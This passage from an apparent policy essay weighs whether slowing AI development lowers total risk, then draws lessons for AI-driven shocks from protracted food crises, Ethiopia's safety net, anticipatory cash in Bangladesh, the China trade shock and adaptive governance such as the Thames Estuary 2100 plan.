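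Casper's comparison with nuclear weapons supports the opposite view, because it gives no date after which the danger ends. Someone who accepts it can still hope that patient institutional work will reduce annual risk, as in the second row of the table. Thorstad's argument concerns the value of the distant future, so a parent who wants their children to live to old age still has good reason to reduce this century's risk, no matter what happens in the next.

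### When faster progress lowers total risk

If each year is dangerous, getting through the dangerous years faster might reduce the overall risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell develop this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, depends on how advanced technology is. Faster growth may raise the hazard rate at first by bringing dangerous technologies sooner. But it also reduces the time humanity spends at each level of technology, and total risk depends on both.

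In the second part of the model, people choose how much consumption to give up for safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they become willing to give up more. In a simple version, the hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential output that people consume rather than give up for safety, and α and β measure how strongly each affects risk.

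If technology doubles and people keep their consumption the same, x halves, so the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(α − β). With α = 1 and β = 2, it halves. As long as β is larger than α, growth can make society safer without making anyone poorer. If α is larger, new technology creates danger faster than sacrifices can remove it, even if all the gains from growth are spent on safety.

Under favourable conditions the hazard rate rises, peaks and then falls. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed a similar path as countries grew richer. With faster growth, society reaches the safe part of the curve sooner. They find that this benefit normally outweighs the extra danger along the way, unless policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself adds enough risk.

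Those exceptions matter a lot for AI. Suppose technology has to pass through ten dangerous levels before it reaches a safe one, and society can spend either four or two years at each. The next table shows how the total risk depends on where the danger comes from.

| Source of danger | Four years per level | Two years per level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year throughout the climb | 33% | 18% |
| 2% at each step up, at either speed | 18% | 18% |
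| 2% at each step when careful, 5% when rushed | 18% | 40% |
| Each new level adds 1% a year until regulators adapt, which takes three years at the slower speed and five at the faster | 26% | 39% |

The first row shows state risk, which hurrying reduces. The second shows transition risk that doesn't depend on speed. In the third, developers skip tests to keep up with rivals, and hurrying more than doubles the total risk.

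The fourth row adds slow adjustment. If regulators always needed three years to make a new technology safe, the total would be 26% whether the climb was fast or slow, because a faster climb would leave more technologies unregulated at once but for a shorter period. Speed becomes harmful when the same staff have to deal with several technologies together and take longer over each, as would happen at the labour ministry with 24 adjustments under way.

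Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, for treating consumption as the source of danger. That assumption fits climate change better than engineered viruses or AI, where the danger comes from the technology itself. The later version partly answers the objection by making risk depend directly on technology. It still assumes that societies will choose sensible amounts of safety, but companies racing one another may not do so even when everyone would prefer to be safer.

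### What this means for slowing AI down

*AI 2040* recommends a ten-year delay in building superintelligence. Suppose that building it now has a 10% chance of ending in permanent catastrophe, and that ten more years of safety research would halve that to 5%. Suppose also that the world faces a 0.5% annual risk of permanent catastrophe from other causes, including less advanced AI, until superintelligence ends that risk. Waiting then gives a total risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.995^10, or about 9.6%, which is barely lower than 10%. If the annual risk were above about 0.54%, the delay would increase the total risk.

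A three-year delay with the same benefit would be much better, bringing the total to 6.4%. A ten-year delay that produced no useful safety research would bring the total to 14.4%, which is much worse than going ahead. Whether to slow down therefore depends heavily on how quickly the extra time makes AI safer.

But this calculation assumes that superintelligence would end the other risks, which is the time-of-perils view. If the 0.5% annual risk instead continues after the transition, the total risk over the next 40 years is 26% with a transition now and 22% with a transition after ten years of research. Waiting no longer adds danger, because those ten years would have been just as dangerous after the transition. People who think AI will leave a permanent danger therefore have less reason to worry about delay than people who expect it to make the world safe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's case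 for speed is similarly strongest for those who expect a safe level of technology to exist and believe society will take the precautions needed to reach it.

A slowdown also has to limit the right measures of AI progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits on measures such as pretraining loss and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems through trial and feedback.

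Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of capability gains that a limit on pretraining could miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

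Limiting computing power might slow progress more broadly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links the length of tasks that AI can complete to growth in computing power, partly because companies also need computers to discover better algorithms. Its model rules out an acceleration sustained by software improvements alone, which is the possibility that most worries Lifland and colleagues. If such an acceleration is possible, unused ideas could accumulate during a pause in large training runs, as they could during a halt. The world would then still face a rushed transition after living through the extra years of background risk.

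## What protracted crises show about repeated shocks

Repeated shocks are most dangerous when each one leaves people and institutions less able to handle the next. Aid agencies know this problem well, because some countries have needed emergency help almost every year for decades. Researchers have also measured how people in richer countries coped with the Covid-19 pandemic and the loss of factory jobs. These crises offer the best available evidence on how long recovery takes and what can shorten it, although AI caused none of them.

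### Emergencies that don't end

FAO's *The State of Food Insecurity in the World* (2010), a joint report with the World Food Programme, argued that the way aid agencies used to think about emergencies didn't fit places like Afghanistan, Somalia and Sudan, which had been in one crisis or another since the 1980s. Agencies had assumed that a drought or war would interrupt a gradual rise in living standards, and that the rise would resume after relief workers had kept people alive through the emergency.

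The report counted a country as being in protracted crisis if it passed three tests:

- It had reported a crisis that required outside help in at least eight of the ten years from 2001 to 2010, or in at least 12 of the 15 years from 1996 to 2010.
- Emergency relief had made up at least 10% of its foreign aid since 2000.
- It was on FAO's list of low-income countries with a food deficit.

Twenty-two countries met the criteria for a protracted crisis. Undernourishment was almost three times as common there as in other developing countries, excluding China and India. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. For example, Sri Lanka, just emerging from a long civil war, missed the list because it had reported a crisis in only seven of the ten years.

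Donors had one budget for short-term relief and another for long-term development, and neither suited a crisis that lasted decades. Farming supported 62% of the people in countries in protracted crisis, but it received about 4% of relief money and 3% of development money. In Somalia, relief made up 64% of all aid. Relief keeps people alive, but most of it does little to repair the wells and rebuild the herds they will need in the next drought.

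FAO also found more undernourishment in countries that had spent more years in crisis, even after allowing for income, education and the quality of government. A 10% increase in years in crisis was associated with a roughly 4% increase in the share of people undernourished. This fits Kasirzadeh's idea that damage accumulates, but it could also mean that the countries with the worst problems stay in crisis longest.

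All 22 countries on FAO's list had been through a war or political crisis. Sixteen had also suffered natural disasters, but none was listed because of natural disasters alone. Bangladesh, which has frequent severe floods, is not on the list. Countries may therefore be able to survive repeated shocks as long as the state keeps working. If so, the political conflict that AI provokes could matter more than the number of cyberattacks or waves of layoffs. The list isn't enough to confirm this, because FAO selected countries that were already in long crises, so we can't tell from it how many others went through similar shocks and recovered.

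### Joining relief to longer-term work

In a crisis that lasts 20 years, the people who hand out food, build irrigation and negotiate ceasefires often work in the same districts for years without planning together. Since the World Humanitarian Summit of 2016, donors and aid agencies have tried to coordinate this work through what they call the humanitarian-development-peace nexus. In 2019, the main donor countries adopted a common standard, which the OECD's *The Humanitarian-Development-Peace Nexus Interim Progress Review* divides into 11 principles for coordination, programmes and funding. UN agencies later signed up to the standard.

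The results have been modest. *Working across the humanitarian-development-peace nexus* (Morinière and Morrison-Métois, 2023) reviewed the evaluations for ALNAP, a network that studies how well humanitarian aid works. The review covered more than 600 evaluations and examined 90 of them closely, according to ALNAP's *What is the Nexus anyway* (2024). Peacebuilding was largely missing, and funding was still a problem. The common standard was a big step forward, but agencies interpreted it in so many ways that staff were confused. Several agencies worked together on only six of the 90 evaluations, so agencies mostly evaluated even their joint work separately.

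Coordination also needs dedicated staff. According to Cooperation Canada (2026), Canada's foreign ministry had a central group and a workplan for the nexus from 2020 to 2022, then moved to a decentralised approach. The review still devotes a chapter to whether the nexus is effective. The OECD's recommendations include training more specialists, using funding to reward cooperation, and investing in national and local institutions.

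Governments would face a similar problem with AI. Kasirzadeh's proposed network of monitoring bodies would need a cybersecurity agency, a labour ministry and an arms-control office to share what they find. The aid agencies' experience suggests that all three could sincerely agree to share their findings and still share little, if each kept its own budget and answered only for its own results.

### Ethiopia's standing safety net

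Ethiopia tried a more direct solution by replacing emergency appeals with a permanent programme. Droughts in 1974 and the early 1980s had led to famines that killed hundreds of thousands of people. During the 1990s, the government asked donors for food aid every year. The aid prevented more mass starvation, but the number of people who needed help rose from 2.1 million in 1996 to about 7.5 million in 2002, and then to 13 million in the drought of 2003.

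In 2005 the government and its donors started the Productive Safety Net Programme. It reached about seven million people a year for about $500 million, or roughly $70 each. Communities chose households that regularly ran short of food, which were then supposed to receive cash or grain for at least three years in a row. About 85% of participants worked for the payments, for example by building terraces that stop rain from washing away soil. The rest, such as elderly widows and people with disabilities, didn't have to work. Most donors pooled their money, and the government's share of the cost rose to 36% by 2020–21.

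*Securing food, building livelihoods* (Hoddinott, Berhane and colleagues, 2024) assessed 15 years of results. The prime minister had ruled out choosing participants at random, so evaluators mostly compared them with similar households outside the programme. Their main measure was the food gap, the number of months a year a household struggled to feed itself. The programme had little effect at first. In the highlands, the evaluations of 2010, 2012 and 2014 found that it shortened the food gap by 35.5% to 48.7%, but later effects were much smaller. In the lowlands it rarely made a clear difference, perhaps partly because rich households there were about as likely to be chosen as destitute ones.

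The programme was less successful at making people wealthier. Its effect on livestock, which is how most of these families save, ranged from a 28% increase in one evaluation to a decrease in another. Many payments were late or smaller than promised, and Hoddinott and colleagues think this explains part of the disappointing record. Households that don't know when they will be paid may still have to sell livestock.

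The same surveys allow a rare measurement of recovery time. Knippenberg and Hoddinott (2017), in *Shocks, social protection, and resilience*, first looked at how drought affected households in general. Soon after a drought, a household had enough food for 1.56 fewer months of the year than it otherwise would have. This shortfall shrank to 0.55 months after two years and 0.35 months after four, which means households had made up about 65% and then 78% of the loss. That is close to the recovery speed in the earlier calculation of accumulated damage, in which a society regained half of any loss every two years.

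Knippenberg and Hoddinott then estimated that average payments from the programme cut the initial damage by 57% and removed the rest within two years, whereas households without payments needed four. In a district where drought returns every three years, households with payments would recover before the next drought, while those without would still be recovering when it came. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on the statistical method. A simpler analysis, which followed the same households over time, found that payments offset only about 0.1 months of the loss. Knippenberg and Hoddinott prefer the larger estimate because its method is meant to correct for the programme's tendency to pay households that were already in trouble. The evidence that payments help is fairly good, but the 57% figure is much less certain.

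The programme's results during the pandemic may be more relevant to AI. By June 2020, the share of households with a food gap had risen by 11.7 percentage points outside the programme but by only 2.4 points within it. Officials had designed the payments for drought, but the payments also helped in a pandemic they had not planned for. Money is useful in many kinds of emergency, so a government can build a payment system before it knows what the next shock will be.

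War was harder to withstand. Tigray had the best record of running the programme for much of its history, but by 2021 the region was in a civil war and evaluators couldn't carry out their survey there.

### Support that grows in an emergency

A permanent programme still has to expand when a shock leaves more people in need. For years Ethiopia ran emergency food aid and its safety net under separate procedures. In 2017 the government began to merge them, so that officials could use one system to support regular participants and add others during a drought.

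In Kenya's dry northern counties, the Hunger Safety Net Programme registered most households in advance and used satellite readings of vegetation to detect drought. In its second phase, about 100,000 households received regular payments. When the readings fell far enough, many of the other registered households received payments too, without waiting for a new appeal.

An automatic rule can still fail if its designers expect every emergency to be short. In the United States, the federal Extended Benefits programme adds weeks of unemployment pay in states where unemployment has risen sharply. Its basic rule requires that at least 5% of insured workers are claiming benefits, and that this share is at least 20% higher than its average for the same season in the previous two years. Suppose the share jumps from 3% to 6% and stays there. In the first year it is double the earlier average, so the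 extra weeks begin. In the second year the average has risen to 4.5%, and 6% is still high enough. In the third year the average is also 6%, so the extra weeks stop, even though no jobs have come back. Congress faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, and in December 2010 it temporarily let states compare the current rate with three earlier years instead of two.

A programme for AI-related unemployment could easily have the same flaw. If AI keeps replacing workers for a decade, a rule triggered by sudden changes will eventually treat high unemployment as normal.

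### Warnings and early payments

Somalia shows how much can depend on how quickly a response follows a warning. In 2010, FAO described the food situation in central and southern Somalia as increasingly worrying, and noted that insecurity had forced almost all international agencies to leave. Forecasters warned that the rains would fail, but most of the aid money came only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Researchers later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people, around half of them young children.

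Another severe drought followed in 2016 and 2017. Donors paid much earlier, agencies sent cash and vouchers to millions of people, and there was no famine. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated about 45,000 extra deaths in 2017 and 2018, less than a fifth of the earlier toll. Early action doesn't explain the whole difference, because agencies could also reach more people in 2017. In 2011 the armed group al-Shabaab had banned many of them from the worst-hit areas, and donors feared breaking American counter-terrorism rules.

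One way to shorten the delay is to set aside money, decide how to spend it, and define the triggers for action before a warning comes. The UN tested this in July 2020 along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, using two triggers. On 4 July, forecasters put the chance of a severe flood above 50%, so staff began phoning households to check their details. On 11 July, the forecast water level passed the second threshold, and three days later the World Food Programme started sending cash. It paid 23,434 poor households enough for about two weeks' food. In the previous year's flood, similar payments had arrived 100 days after the peak.

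Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) studied the results in *The Importance of Being Early*. The World Food Programme had used a single mobile-payment company, so households on its lists without a working account at that company received nothing. Pople and colleagues compared 6,803 households that were due to receive the cash with 2,235 that were not. The two groups lived in the same villages and were similar in most measured ways, though the recipients were slightly better educated. The groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't cover, such as income before the flood.

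About three months later, children in the households that received cash were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before. These households had lost fewer animals and crops, and they rated their lives at about 2.4 out of 10, compared with 2.0 in the other group. They had been 23% more likely to move livestock to safety before the flood. In a second survey two months later, they were 62% less likely to recall an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. By then, children in both groups were eating about equally well, but adults in the households that had received cash still had a better diet.

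These are good results for a small, one-off payment, but they show only that early cash is better than no cash. No group received the same amount just after the flood, so Pople and colleagues couldn't directly test whether paying early is better than paying then. Other evidence on early payments in Bangladesh is weaker. Gros describes a study in which recipients were nearly three times as likely to evacuate adults, but no more likely to evacuate children or protect their belongings, and no less likely to borrow.

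Early payment also depends on good forecasts. Suppose $100 prevents $150 of harm if it arrives before a flood and $90 if it arrives afterwards. If no flood comes, the early payment is still worth $60 to a poor family, while an agency that waited has the whole $100 to spend elsewhere. Paying early is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 40%. If a false alarm wasted all the money, the chance would have to be above 62.5%.

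Bangladesh can meet that standard because it has invested in river forecasting for decades. Nobody has a comparable way to forecast AI-driven cyberattacks or layoffs, and some false alarms would do damage, such as one that leads a hospital to disconnect its network for an attack that never comes. For most AI shocks, a more realistic trigger would be an event that has already begun. For example, a government could agree in advance to release emergency money once ten hospitals have lost their computer systems in the same week. This wouldn't prevent the first losses, but it could save the weeks that officials would otherwise spend deciding whether to pay.

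### How long people and budgets hold out

Protective measures also have to keep working when people grow impatient with them. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, officials worried that the public would tire of restrictions, but many behavioural scientists replied that there was little evidence for this. Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, using nearly 239,000 survey responses from 14 countries and mobile-phone data from 124. They measured how behaviour changed between March and December 2020, after allowing for changes in the rules.

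The table shows the average change on a five-point scale since the first month of restrictions.

| Behaviour | After 5–6 months | After 7–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

People became less willing to keep their distance from one another, though they partly resumed doing so later in the year. Over the same months they increasingly wore masks. Petherick and colleagues point out that distancing is very hard on people and the strain builds up over time, whereas wearing a mask takes little effort and can become a habit. Distancing declined less in countries where people trusted one another more.

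The study couldn't establish why behaviour changed, and it covers less than a year, not the decades that AI disruption would last. Still, it suggests that governments shouldn't assume people will tolerate every precaution indefinitely, or that they will inevitably tire of them all. People soon stop noticing a second login step for a bank account, much like a mask, but few hospital staff would willingly keep working on paper for months, which is more like distancing.

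Governments lose interest too. Health experts describe a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which funding rises during an outbreak and falls once it ends. The phrase appears in the title of *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, a 2017 report on pandemic funding by an international working group that the World Bank set up. In the United States, the nonprofit Trust for America's Health found that the main federal grant for state and local health emergencies fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020. Federal money for preparing hospitals fell by almost half over a similar period. Both declines would be larger after adjusting for inflation.

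Neglect can lead governments to fund one emergency with money meant for another. In February 2016, President Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus, but Congress didn't approve funding until late September, and then only $1.1 billion. While it waited, the administration moved $589 million from other programmes, most of it from money for Ebola. The government that empties its contingency fund in year 2 of the thirty-year illustration similarly spends money it may need for later emergencies.

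Preventing a disaster makes the cycle worse, because voters don't see what they paid for. A cybersecurity agency that goes five years without a major failure may look like a good place to save money.

### Places that recover before their people do

Most of the evidence from aid programmes comes from poor countries, but the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that rich ones can also be slow to recover. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), they compared American local labour markets whose industries faced a surge of Chinese imports with those that faced little new competition. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to these imports.

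Many workers laid off during the surge in Chinese imports did not find jobs in other industries or move to other regions, although economists had generally expected them to. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported that the surge had levelled off around 2010, but the most affected places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. Government benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income.

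Their later study with two colleagues, *Places versus People* (2025), found that total employment in the affected places more than recovered after 2010. But most of the growth came from people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived, along with immigrants and other newcomers, and many of the new jobs were in lower-paid services such as retail and hospitality. The former factory workers mostly didn't share in the recovery. A labour ministry that counted only jobs could therefore declare a town recovered while the people who had been hurt were no better off.

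These studies compare places, so they don't show whether trade with China made the country as a whole poorer. Cheaper goods benefited consumers everywhere, and some jobs may have moved to other regions. The studies are much stronger evidence that losses can stay with particular people and places for decades, even in a rich country with a growing economy.

Losing a job to new technology may have similarly lasting effects. A newsletter from the consultancy Whiteboard Advisors mentions Goldman Sachs research in which workers displaced by new technologies earned less and had less secure jobs over the next ten years than people who had never been displaced.

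AI could also shrink office work without many layoffs, if companies stopped hiring. That would spare experienced workers but harm people trying to start a career, who have no former employer and usually can't claim unemployment benefits. A safety net that responds to layoffs would miss them, and so would the unemployment fund in year 9 of the illustration, even if the government had kept it full.

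Office workers may recover faster than factory workers did, because many live in large cities with varied employers and many have degrees. But Chinese imports eventually stopped surging, whereas AI could keep improving and take over the jobs that displaced workers move into. For example, an accountant who spends three years retraining as a financial adviser could finish just as AI becomes able to do that job too.

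### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Much of the crisis funding in Ethiopia, Somalia and Bangladesh came from countries that weren't in crisis. An AI shock could hit most rich countries at once, because they use the same few models and software suppliers, and then nobody outside would be able to pay. Rich countries have advantages that Somalia lacked, including working tax systems and the ability to borrow, which they could use to build reserves. But they would have to do it between shocks, when governments tend to cut preparedness budgets.

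Floods and droughts are also familiar. Ethiopia's programme took about five years to produce large benefits, and its managers could keep improving it because each drought resembled the last. If every generation of AI causes a different kind of disruption, governments will have less time to learn from mistakes. Skills that work in many emergencies, such as finding people and paying them quickly, should stay useful longer than plans for a specific attack or industry.

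Unlike a flood, an attacker can adapt to the rules for releasing emergency money. If a government announces that it will release money once ten hospitals go offline, attackers might stop at nine, or disable ten small ones to drain the fund before a larger attack. Officials may have to keep some thresholds secret, which would make it harder for the public to check whether the government acted on time.

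The largest difference is that people may never be able to return to work they lose to AI. Ethiopian farmers need help until the next good harvest. If AI permanently replaces most accountants, temporary payments would only delay their loss of income. They would need new work that AI won't soon take over, or a lasting income from another source. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a lasting income from the government could leave citizens with little power over the government, a danger that hardly arises when payments are small and people still earn most of their living.

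## Whether adaptive governance works in practice

The managers of Ethiopia's safety net could improve it from one drought to the next, and adaptive governance tries to make this kind of learning routine. Researchers have studied the idea for about fifty years, mostly in forests, fisheries and rivers. A few programmes have done it well for decades, but many more governments have promised it than have carried it out.

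### From forests to institutions

The idea of adaptive governance owes a lot to research on an insect, the spruce budworm. The budworm is very rare in eastern Canada until several dry years coincide with mature forest. Then its numbers surge and it kills most of the mature balsam fir. The ecologist Holling (1973) noted that this had happened six times since the early 1700s. Spruce and birch suffer less, and fir would crowd them out without the outbreaks, so the wild swings in the insect's numbers help the forest keep its mix of trees.

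Holling used such cases to separate stability, which means returning quickly to an earlier state, from resilience, which means persisting through disturbance. A system that recovers quickly from ordinary shocks can still be close to a change it can't reverse. In a 17-year grazing experiment in Arizona, trees and shrubs spread through grassland. Once they were large and dense enough to take most of the moisture, removing the cattle no longer brought the grass back.

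Managers who aim for the highest steady output can therefore make a sudden collapse more likely. Holling advised them to keep their options open, preserve variety and expect surprises. A health ministry that put every hospital on the same well-tested AI system might have fewer small failures each year, but one flaw could disable them all. Resilience in Holling's sense isn't a sufficient goal for a society, though, because a system can be resilient even when many of its members die. The forest survives outbreaks that kill most of its mature fir trees.

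Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters later developed adaptive management, which treats policies as experiments. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) describes how scientists and managers first build a model from what they already know, then use it to discard policies that can't work and find the most important gaps in their knowledge. They then try out policies on a large enough scale to fill those gaps.

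Small trials can miss large effects. Walters and a colleague wanted to cut fishing across the Fraser River system in British Columbia to see whether sockeye salmon would recover. Government biologists preferred a cheaper test at one or a few spawning sites, which couldn't have shown whether fish would return to places they had abandoned. Pink salmon had already returned to one upriver tributary, where a few thousand appeared in the early 1950s and several million were returning by the late 1980s. Similarly, a trial of AI tutors in three schools could measure pupils' test scores, but not what happens to teacher recruitment once every school uses them.

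*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) widened the subject from managers to institutions, because people who share a resource also disagree about values and have unequal power. In Maine, lobster fishers strongly influenced the rules they fished under and largely obeyed them. Fishers of cod and similar species were given rules from above, based on models they didn't believe, and complied much less. The lobster case counts against the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that only central government or private ownership could stop people from ruining what they share. Dietz and colleagues added that even good rules have to keep changing, because new technology lets people do more damage and people learn to get around them.

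Folke, Hahn and colleagues (2005), in *Adaptive Governance of Social-Ecological Systems*, looked at who does this work and emphasised trusted leaders, informal networks and "bridging organizations" that make it easier to cooperate and settle disputes. They also thought a crisis could be an opportunity to move to a better arrangement. However, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's short summary of this research, *Insight #3 Adaptive governance* (2016), notes that abrupt change requires a different theoretical analysis, which is a serious limitation for anyone who expects AI to bring abrupt changes.

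### The working parts

Adaptive governance needs monitoring that captures the right details. In the 1980s, Canadian scientists believed that northern cod were recovering, and the government allowed generous catches. The scientists had treated several populations as one and relied on figures from offshore boats. Inshore fishers, who were catching smaller and smaller fish, doubted the estimates, but officials ignored them. The fishery collapsed and the government closed it. National employment figures could mislead a labour ministry in the same way if AI mainly stops firms from hiring young people.

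Deliberate experiments help officials work out what caused a change. On the Columbia River, dam operators let more water through each spring to speed young salmon to the sea, which cost over $40 million a year in lost electricity. Hatcheries, fish survival at sea and other uses of the river were changing too, so nobody could tell whether the water helped. Walters suggested varying the flow from year to year on a planned schedule, so that any effect would follow that schedule. A regulator unsure whether to cap the number of orders an AI agent may place could likewise introduce the cap in some industries a year before others.

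Dietz and colleagues also recommend several layers of authority with overlapping powers. One body may notice what another misses, and someone who gets around one rule may still be caught by the next. But Walters found that the experiments that went ahead mostly had one lead agency and a few dedicated people, while planning floundered in places like the Florida Everglades, where several agencies shared responsibility. Overlapping powers may make it harder to agree on deliberate tests, so several bodies could monitor an AI rule while one of them has clear authority to run trials.

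The last part is scheduled revision. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, look for an advance commitment to re-examine a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. The commitment encourages the evidence-gathering, because funders have little reason to pay for research on a question that officials consider closed.

Regulators could apply an approach from medicine to AI. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes adaptive licensing, in which regulators approve a drug earlier than usual but with conditions, limit it to suitable patients, track what happens to them and revise the licence. An AI company could similarly release a model to selected users first, but this works only while the company can withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. Walters considered irreversible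 decisions the hardest to handle, and advised looking for a reversible step that would provide some of the same lessons.

### Planning for a rising sea

Large flood defences take decades to build, and nobody knows exactly how fast the sea will rise. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out a method for this kind of problem:

1. Planners decide what they want to achieve and which future conditions are uncertain.
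2. They list possible measures and work out when each would stop being good enough. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this point an adaptation tipping point.
3. They join the measures into sequences, or pathways, which they often draw like a metro map. Where one line ends, they have to change to another.
4. They choose what to do now, which later options to keep open and which signals will tell them to switch.
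5. They monitor those signals and revise the plan.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London and its surroundings follows the same logic. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. Its biggest decision is about the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against high tides.

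The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives seven options for managing flood risk at the end of the century. The barrier has to close more often as the sea rises, and once closures pass a certain threshold, engineers can't maintain it properly. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* calls for a choice by 2040 so that the chosen option can be in place by 2070. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) describes ten indicators, including sea level, that officials track to decide whether these dates are still right.

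The trigger is the threshold minus the change expected during the lead time. Suppose a sea defence stops being adequate once the sea has risen 90 cm, and its replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, work has to start when it has risen 60 cm (90 − 30 × 1). If it rises by 1.5 cm a year, work has to start at 45 cm, so planners have to watch the rate of change as well as the level.

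The first full review changed two of the plan's four main dates.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, so the 2070 date could stay. But the barrier was closing more often. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave it open on more high tides, so those walls had to come sooner. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also moved the decision on the barrier earlier, leaving 30 years to carry it out instead of 20.

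The reviews have continued, and the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page has included a summary of the 15-year review since August 2026. But the hardest part of bringing a deadline forward is still to come, because hundreds of other owners will have to pay for higher walls. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021) quotes the chair of the review's advisory group as saying that the agency is responsible for only 12% of more than 3,000 flood defences.

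### The same method for hospital software

An AI version could use one indicator, the median number of days between the announcement of a flaw in hospital software and the first attack that uses it. Suppose this is now 38 days and falls by eight days a year as attackers get better AI. Hospitals take 14 days to fix a flaw themselves. A national repair team could do it in three days but would take two years to set up. Rebuilding the most important systems to work without an internet connection would take four years.

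| Measure | Stops being enough when attackers need | Time to put in place | Start work when attackers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals fix their own software | 14 days | Already in place | – |
| A national team fixes it | 3 days | 2 years | 14 + 2 × 8 = 30 days |
| Critical systems work offline | No limit in this example | 4 years | 3 + 4 × 8 = 35 days |

The indicator reaches 35 days after about five months and 30 days after a year. The health ministry therefore has to start rebuilding systems before it sets up the repair team, even though it will need the team first. A government that waited for each measure to fail before starting the next would be years too late.

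The example also shows where AI differs from the sea. If the indicator started falling by 16 days a year, the trigger for the repair team would be 46 days, and the indicator, at 38, would already be below it. A new model could also cut the indicator from 38 days to five in a week, and no trigger could then give two years' warning. Shortening the lead time would help with both problems. If the ministry had already hired and trained the core of the team, and the team needed only three months to start work, the trigger would drop from 30 days to 16.

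### How often governments have done it

Over about 20 years, Walters took part in 25 exercises to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and repetition. In two other cases, nobody could find a practical experiment. The rest either ended without a visible result or got stuck working on computer models. The projects Walters joined may not be typical, and agencies can learn something from a flawed experiment. But it would still be a poor result if only 8% of plans led to well-designed experiments.

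McCray and colleagues found a similar gap in American regulation. They collected 32 federal initiatives for revising rules, then excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiatives had happened or had changed anything important. The excluded initiatives included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing rules, but only the Bush initiative left a public account of what agencies had done.

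Other initiatives failed in one of two ways. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence on their effects, which McCray and colleagues call changing without learning. Others gathered evidence but didn't act on it. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but staff didn't know of any rule that had changed as a result. Only five of the 32 initiatives both gathered evidence and used it to revise policy. The search was informal and covered one country before 2010, so it can't give a precise rate, but it shows that a promise to review rules achieves little without money and a procedure for carrying it out.

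The best of the five is the Environmental Protection Agency's review of its limits on six common air pollutants, which Congress requires every five years. Agency scientists summarise the evidence, and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. For fine particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. Regulators had started with visible smoke, then turned to particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and later to those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness.

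The agency often missed its deadlines, and some reviews began only after a lawsuit. Even so, the programme may have produced most of the benefit of all federal regulation. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean air rules accounted for about three quarters of the total benefit, and that controlling particles accounted for 90% of the clean air benefit, or roughly two thirds of the total.

In aviation, safety reviews are prompted by accidents rather than scheduled in advance. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight. The board has made more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them.

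### Why it is rare

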